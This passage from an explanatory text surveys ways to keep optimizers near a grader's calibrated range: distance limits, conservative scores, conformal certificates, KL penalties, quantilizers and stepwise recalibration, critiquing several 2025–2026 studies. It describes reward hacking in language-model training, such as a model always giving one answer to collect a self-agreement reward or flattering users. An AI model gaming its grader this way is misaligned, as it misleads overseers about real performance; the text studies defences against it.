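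A second instrument that works on a different principle can help even when it covers the same range as the first. Chemical Processing's *Instrument Recalibration Solves Vacuum Tower Flooding* describes another tower whose level instrument showed 40 percent although the liquid stood above the instrument's upper connection. A sight glass, which lets people see the liquid directly, covered the same span and was full. It could not show how high the liquid had risen, but it showed that the 40 percent reading was wrong.

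A disagreement between two instruments does not show which one is wrong. In the ozone case, the error was in the established ground station's readings, not in the satellite readings that were under suspicion. A third instrument can settle the question, as the Halley Bay readings would have, if it does not share a weakness with either of the others. But learned graders often share weaknesses. For example, two reward models trained on the same comparisons may both overrate long answers.

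## Keeping the search near calibrated conditions and extending the range

A developer who has neither a full list of conditions nor an independent second grader still has the calibration data, the examples on which someone compared the grader with a trusted judgement. Requiring the optimizer to stay near these examples, or near a policy that people already trust, can replace a written limit.

### A limit on distance from the data

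The simplest rule accepts a new state *s* only if its distance *d(s)* to the nearest calibration point is below some limit. Before measuring this distance, an engineer divides each recorded feature by its standard deviation, so that metres and degrees become comparable.

The rule assumes that the error changes gradually. If it is at most *U* at every calibration point and changes by at most *L* per unit of distance, then

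|*R(s)* − *Q(s)*| ≤ *U* + *L* × *d(s)*.

*L* is usually unknown, and it can be very large at a change of regime. A mercury thermometer works at −37 °F but not two degrees lower, because the mercury freezes. The distance also depends on which features are recorded. If the calibration file for a soil probe doesn't record salt, a salted field looks the same as the others.

In *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design*, Fath Lipaei, Ghaemi and Sabzikari (2025) searched for glider wings with a surrogate and limited how far candidates could be from its training data. The surrogate was a group of five neural networks that imitated Tornado, a program that calculates the airflow over a wing. They trained it on 73,000 of their 150,000 Tornado simulations. They limited each candidate's average distance to the 20 nearest training points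 to 1.38, a limit that 95 percent of a separate set of simulations met.

The search covered 16,384 wing shapes, each at three speeds. A shape passed if it met the distance limit and if its lift, stability and loads were acceptable across the whole predicted margin of error. The team chose 20 of the 2,998 shapes that passed before running Tornado on those 20 at all three speeds. All 60 runs met the requirements. In 58 runs, all 14 quantities fell within their predicted margins, and in the other two the drag was slightly above its margin.

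The result is good, but it is little evidence about the effect of the distance limit. Without the limit, only 79 more shapes would have passed, for a total of 3,077, and the team simulated none of those 79. Every shape also had dimensions within the ranges of the training data, so the search could not go very far from that data. Tornado, which ignores friction and cannot represent a stall, supplied both the training data and the final test. The 60 runs therefore show that the surrogate still matched Tornado after optimization, but not how well Tornado matches a real wing.

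Another of their tests gives a better reason for a limit. It used 12,000 simulations chosen from extreme conditions, more than half of them beyond the limit. All 14 quantities lay within their margins in only 74 percent of these simulations, compared with 95 percent of ordinary ones. Setting wider margins for more distant designs raised the 74 percent to 91 percent, but made the margins 55 percent wider on average.

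A distance limit does not help with a gap inside the instrument's valid range. The robot was already opening the wrong drawer before training, so a limit based on its early attempts would have allowed it to keep doing so.

### Scores that fall away from the data

A *conservative model* lets the optimizer leave the familiar region but lowers the score there. Some developers train several graders and use the lowest score, the same rule as for the two furnace instruments. As *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains, one grader that does not overrate the output is enough. Others take the average score and subtract a penalty that grows with the disagreement between the graders. A third approach changes the training of a single surrogate. Training normally minimizes the prediction error on known designs, and the developer adds the term

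*α* × (average score of designs an optimizer finds − average score of known designs),

which pushes down the scores of the designs that the optimizer likes best.

Methods that use several graders assume the graders disagree where they are wrong, but graders with similar training are less likely to do so. In the glider study, margins based only on the spread of the five networks were supposed to hold 95 percent of the time, but they contained all 14 quantities in only 10 of the 60 runs. The margins that worked came from comparing the networks with simulations not used in training.

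Someone also has to decide how fast the score should fall outside the calibrated range. Suppose the farm program, whose monitor is accurate only up to one bag of fertilizer, subtracts *k*(*x* − 1)² from the reading when it uses *x* bags. The reading rises by 0.9 tonnes a bag, so the score peaks at *x* = 1 + 0.45/*k*. With *k* at 0.45, the program uses two bags and adds 1.6 tonnes to the harvest. With *k* at 0.1125 it uses five, the true optimum, and with *k* at 0.05 it uses ten and adds nothing. Nobody can tell which *k* is right from the monitor's straight line.

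### Certificates for single designs

*Conformal prediction* turns a surrogate's past errors into a margin for a new prediction. For a design *x*, let *μ(x)* be the predicted value and *σ(x)* the surrogate's own estimate of its uncertainty. To get a lower bound that should hold 90 percent of the time, an engineer can proceed as follows:

1. Hold back some measured designs from both the training and the search.
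2. For each one, calculate (*μ(x)* − *y*)/*σ(x)*, where *y* is the measured value.
3. Find the number *q* that 90 percent of these results do not exceed, with a small correction for the limited number of designs.
4. Give each new design the lower bound *μ(x)* − *q* × *σ(x)*, and accept it only if this bound reaches the target.

The bound holds at least 90 percent of the time if the new designs come from the same source as the held-back ones. Designs proposed by an optimizer don't meet this condition, because the optimizer selects for high predictions.

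Choi (2026), in *Conformal Candidate Certification for Offline Model-Based Optimization*, corrects for this by giving more weight to held-back designs of the kind the optimizer favours. If the optimizer multiplies a design's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(*μ(x)*/*T*), where a lower *T* means stronger optimization, the right weight is also e^(*μ(x)*/*T*). The method also weights the new design and treats its unknown error as infinite. Suppose 99 held-back designs have a weight of 1 each and the new design has a weight of 20. The new design's share of the total weight is 20/119, or 17 percent. Because this is more than the 10 percent allowed for failures, *q* is infinite and the design gets no certificate.

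Choi's guarantee holds only if the weights are correct and the relation between designs and their true values stays the same. The original data must also come from a distribution that covers everything the optimizer may propose, because weighting can't correct for regions where the data had no chance of falling.

In Choi's experiment, the surrogate was trained on inputs from −1.5 to 1.5, while all the candidates lay between 1.55 and 3.0. The true function had a good region near 1.85 and a bad one near 2.58, and the surrogate badly overrated the bad one. Across 40 repetitions with 300 candidates each, the surrogate predicted that every candidate would meet the target, but only 41 percent did. Ordinary conformal bounds, meant to hold 90 percent of the time, held for 41.6 percent of the candidates. The weighted bounds held for 99.0 percent and certified 16.7 percent of the candidates with almost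 no false acceptances, which left about three fifths of the good candidates uncertified.

If the held-back points also lay between −1.5 and 1.5, the guarantee would apply to no candidate. Choi does not give their location, but the published formulas suggest that some were further out or that the measurements were noisy. Inside the training range, the surrogate overestimates by at most about one unit of *σ*. Bounds based only on exact measurements from that range would have held for fewer than one candidate in ten, rather than the 41.6 percent that Choi reports. Choi also constructed *σ* with a bump at 2.60, almost exactly where the surrogate's error is largest. The uncertainty estimates of real surrogates may not match their errors so closely. The experiment supports the weighting well, but it is only weak evidence that a certificate can extend beyond all calibration data.

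### KL penalties in practice

People who train language models more often measure the distance from an earlier policy than from a set of examples. Nathan Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book first posted in 2025 and since updated, reports that most systems for learning from human feedback use a KL penalty as of 2026. The reference policy is often the model as it stood after learning from example answers, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The training program usually charges the penalty for each *token*, a word or piece of a word:

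*β* × (ln *π*(token) − ln *π₀*(token)),

where both probabilities depend on the question and the text so far. If the reference policy gave a token a probability of 20 percent and the new policy gives it 80 percent, the charge is *β* × ln 4, or about 1.4*β*.

The KL penalty protects against errors in the grader only if the grader is accurate on the outputs that the reference policy tends to produce. Even then, heavy-tailed errors can make it ineffective, as an earlier section explained. Total KL divergence can also stay small when the few tokens that matter change a lot. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) examines this weakness in training where a model answers the same question several times and earns a reward for agreeing with its own majority. The model can collect the reward by always giving the same final answer. If the reference policy gave that answer 10 percent of the time, the switch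 would add ln 10, or about 2.3 units of KL divergence, while changing 1,000 tokens of reasoning by 0.01 units each would add 10.

The penalty also does not forbid anything that the reference policy sometimes does. The best policy under the penalty makes low-scoring outputs rarer but still produces them. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that reducing them any further lowers the penalized score.

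*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control a "last-resort hedge", because it limits how far a policy can move but does not improve the grader. It also notes that two large projects in 2025 trained reasoning models without a KL penalty. At least one used fixed rules to decide the reward. A rule that compares a number with the correct answer has a much wider range of validity than a learned grader, so that project's success is little evidence about whether the penalty is needed with a learned grader.

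### Quantilizers

A *quantilizer* limits each action separately. Jessica Taylor of MIRI, a research institute that studies AI risk, proposed the idea in 2015. The announcement, MIRI's *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an AI system that makes money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. Instead of choosing the action with the best score, a quantilizer

1. starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as what human operators do,
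2. ranks those actions by the proxy, and
3. picks at random from the top fraction *q*, in proportion to the trusted probabilities.

No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was. For any cost that is never negative, it follows that

average cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × average cost of the trusted distribution.

This holds even if nobody can describe the harm. Suppose that one time in 10,000, a furnace operator aims a burner at the thermocouple, which gives the highest readings. A maximizer would choose this every time, but a quantilizer with *q* at 1 percent would choose it at most 1 percent of the time. That quantilizer's KL divergence from the operators is ln 100, or about 4.6. Another policy with the same divergence could aim the burner at the thermocouple 57 percent of the time, because a KL limit restricts only the average change.

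The bound is useful only if actions drawn from the trusted distribution seldom cause serious harm. *when to use quantilization*, an online post, argues that this assumption is often reasonable, since people may leave some failures out of an objective but are unlikely to leave out mistakes they often make themselves. The argument is less convincing for harms that people cause without noticing. If every operator slowly ruins the thermocouples, a quantilizer will too, possibly at a higher rate.

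Repeated choices weaken the protection. If a program picks from the top tenth at each of ten steps, a particular sequence can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as before. Applying the rule once to the whole plan avoids this, but then the program can only choose among plans that the operators might have followed from start to finish. *explained simply quantilizers* says the method trades some capability for safety, with *q* setting the balance.

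*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) tested quantilizing agents in a small simulated grid. One square showed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing, while one to four goal squares were truly worth 0.9. An ordinary Q-learning agent spent nearly all its time on the false square. The quantilizing agents observed about the same reward but earned much more true reward, although their results varied more. Their best setting depended on the number of goal squares, which a designer might not know.

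### Close to the policy but far from the grader's data

KL penalties and quantilizers keep a system near a reference policy, but that policy can itself be outside the range where the grader is known to be accurate. Distance limits and certificates instead keep the system near the data that establish this range. Suppose a reward model has been checked on answers of 50 to 400 words, but the reference policy writes 900-word answers. When training starts, the KL divergence is zero and every answer is already outside the range. The KL penalty would also discourage the policy from moving into the range by learning to write 300-word answers.

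The two agree better if people compare answers that the reference policy wrote. They can still separate later, because a policy with a limited KL divergence can produce some kinds of answer that were rare in those comparisons.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that more caution early in training was followed by more reward hacking. They trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter language model on a fixed set of human preferences, each with a different strength of penalty for departing from the reference policy. They then trained each version further on school mathematics problems, using the average score of three reward models as the objective, and checked the answers separately. They measured damage by adding up how far the reward models' average score rose above true performance, with both taken relative to their starting values.

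| Penalty strength *β* | Damage |
|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 |

Sahoo and colleagues fitted the curve *aβ*^*b* + *c* to these results and recommended keeping *β* below about 1.08. As they acknowledge, the curve has three adjustable parameters and was fitted to only three points, so it fits perfectly whatever the true relationship is. Three unrelated results would also be in increasing order by chance one time in six.

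Another problem with the experiment is that *β* also set the strength of the penalty in the later training, so either stage could have caused the difference. There is also little support for the proposed explanation that a strong early penalty makes the model's answers less varied and therefore more exposed to flaws in the reward models. The measured variety was almost the same in all three versions, and the proof in the appendix implies that a stronger penalty should increase variety. The damage measure is also unstable. At one point the gap between grader and truth reached about minus 3 million, which suggests that one of the starting values was close to zero.

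With the strongest penalty, the answers were slightly closer to the reward models' training data than with the weakest, yet the reward models disagreed about them more. Those models had been trained on general preference data, and the later task was mathematics. Being somewhat closer to the average training example may not help much if the question is of an unfamiliar kind. The study does not establish that a stronger penalty makes things worse, but it does give a reason not to treat *β* as a measure of the grader's reliability.

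### Advancing in steps

A forge that needs steel at 1,150 °C gains little from a rule that keeps the furnace below 1,100. To go further safely, somebody has to extend the calibration:

1. Let the optimizer search slightly beyond the calibrated region.
2. Measure its proposals with a trusted method, along with some random states nearby.
3. Recalibrate the grader with the new measurements, and check that it still agrees with the old ones where the two sets overlap.
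4. If the remaining errors are small enough, add the new conditions to the range. If not, go back and take a smaller step.
5. Repeat from the new limit.

The random states help to show whether the grader is inaccurate throughout the new region or only on the optimizer's favourites.

On the farm, this means trying two bags and weighing the harvest. One bag added 0.9 tonnes and two add 1.6, and the simplest curve through these results is *x* − 0.1*x*². This curve happens to be correct, so the program could go straight to its peak at five bags. But if the scales showed 1.75 tonnes instead of 1.6, the new curve would put the best amount at 18.5 bags. The program should therefore try three bags next. The mistaken curve predicts 2.55 tonnes there, but the field yields 2.1, which exposes the error before the program tries 18.5.

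There is a theoretical reason to measure what the optimizer proposes rather than collect more ordinary examples. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews proofs that, for some problems, no method can reliably find a good solution from any practical number of random examples. This holds even when a model can learn to predict the true value accurately on average and an optimizer with access to the true value would quickly find a good solution. The random examples contain too little information about the few places that matter. The paper also proves that, for several common search methods, it is enough for the grader to be accurate along the optimizer's path. Nobody knows this path in advance, because it depends on the grader, so measuring and optimizing have to alternate.

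### The cost of new measurements

Each round needs more trusted measurements and, for a language model, another training run. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (Fadhel, Tran and colleagues, 2026) notes that laboratory tests of drugs are slow and that testing a new controller for a self-driving car can be dangerous. They instead extrapolate on purpose, first training a surrogate on artificial functions that resemble the known data. This helped on their benchmarks, but it assumes that the real function still resembles the artificial ones beyond the known data.

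In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the cost by choosing better examples for experts to label before the final training. In their method, *envelope sampling*, a developer works out which outputs a model would produce if trained against the current, flawed judge. Experts label a sample of these outputs, with extra weight on the rarer ones. The developer then uses these labels to correct the judge and trains the original model against the corrected version.

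They prove that the loss from using the corrected judge instead of the true reward is at most

(*C*/2*β*) × *V*,

where *β* is the strength of the KL penalty and *V* is the variance of the judge's remaining error on the kind of outputs that the experts labelled. The coverage factor *C* compares how often an optimized model might produce an output with how often it appears among those to be labelled, and takes the largest such ratio. If training could raise an answer from 0.1 percent of the labelled outputs to half of all outputs, *C* is at least 500.

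In a simplified model, the judge overrates 1,000 different bad answers, which together make up 0.1 percent of ordinary outputs, and labelling an answer corrects the judge only for that answer. By their theorem, 1.8 million labels on ordinary outputs would almost certainly leave enough errors for strong optimization to exploit. About 20,000 labels chosen by their method would correct all 1,000 errors with 95 percent confidence. A real judge should also learn something about similar answers from each correction, so it would probably need fewer labels in both cases.

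They also tried the method on written notes of medical visits and on a test of whether a model flatters its user. Reward hacking persisted when they corrected the judge with ordinary outputs but decreased when they used envelope samples. The method assumes that the current judge is fairly close to the truth, which they say people usually cannot verify.

### When no trusted method reaches further

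Recalibration also passes on the trusted method's errors. If the glider search moved to wings that stall, more Tornado simulations would agree with the surrogate, because Tornado cannot represent a stall. The team would need a more detailed flow calculation or a wind tunnel. Similarly, if an AI system writes a proof or program that no available expert or tool can judge, more opinions from the same experts do not extend the grader's range.

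The instrument's owner can stop at the last conditions that somebody has checked, or combine several rough checks that rest on different assumptions, as Daniell did with fuel and melting metals. Such checks can reveal an error of thousands of degrees, but they can't show that a reading is within 10 degrees of the true temperature. Going beyond the checked conditions is sometimes worth the risk, but a reading there is an extrapolation and should not be reported with the uncertainty stated for the old range.

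### How much improvement restraint gives up

The farm allows a direct comparison because its true curve is known. Suppose ten bags are available and past farmers used anywhere from zero to one bag, with all amounts equally common.

| Restraint | Bags used | True extra yield (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 |
| KL penalty to the farmers' past choices | at most 1 | at most 0.9 |
| Quantilizer on the top tenth of those choices | 0.9 to 1 | 0.86 on average |
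| Conformal certificate from past harvests | at most 1 | at most 0.9 |
| Distance limit of one bag beyond the data | 2 | 1.6 |
| Conservative penalty, *k* = 0.45 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Conservative penalty, *k* = 0.05 | 10 | 0 |
| One more bag each season, with every harvest weighed | 5, after a sixth season shows a fall | 2.5 |

The KL penalty, the quantilizer and the certificate cannot go beyond one bag, because nobody in the past did. A KL penalty on a language model has no such hard limit, because the model gives almost every text some small probability. The distance limit and the conservative penalties can do better or worse, depending on a number that somebody has to guess. Advancing in steps finds the best amount but takes six seasons.

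Real design problems differ greatly in how much room there is to improve on the best design in the data. Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, compared methods on a set of standard tasks, with scores scaled from 0 for the worst known design to 1 for the best. On a task about DNA sequences that bind to a protein, their method raised the best score from 0.439 in the available data to 0.988. On a task about the body shape of a four-legged robot, the best score rose only from 0.884 to 0.959.

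They also prove an upper limit on how often a surrogate ranks a good design below a bad one. The limit rises with the distance between the best designs and the data, and they conclude that no method is reliable when this distance is large. A high upper limit allows frequent errors but does not prove that they occur. In a test on a simple function, however, their surrogates did make more errors farther from the data.

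Their scores on the design tasks also depend on a final round of trusted measurement. Each method proposed 128 designs, and the researchers evaluated all of them with the true objective and took the best result as the method's score. A laboratory that could test only one proposal might do much worse.
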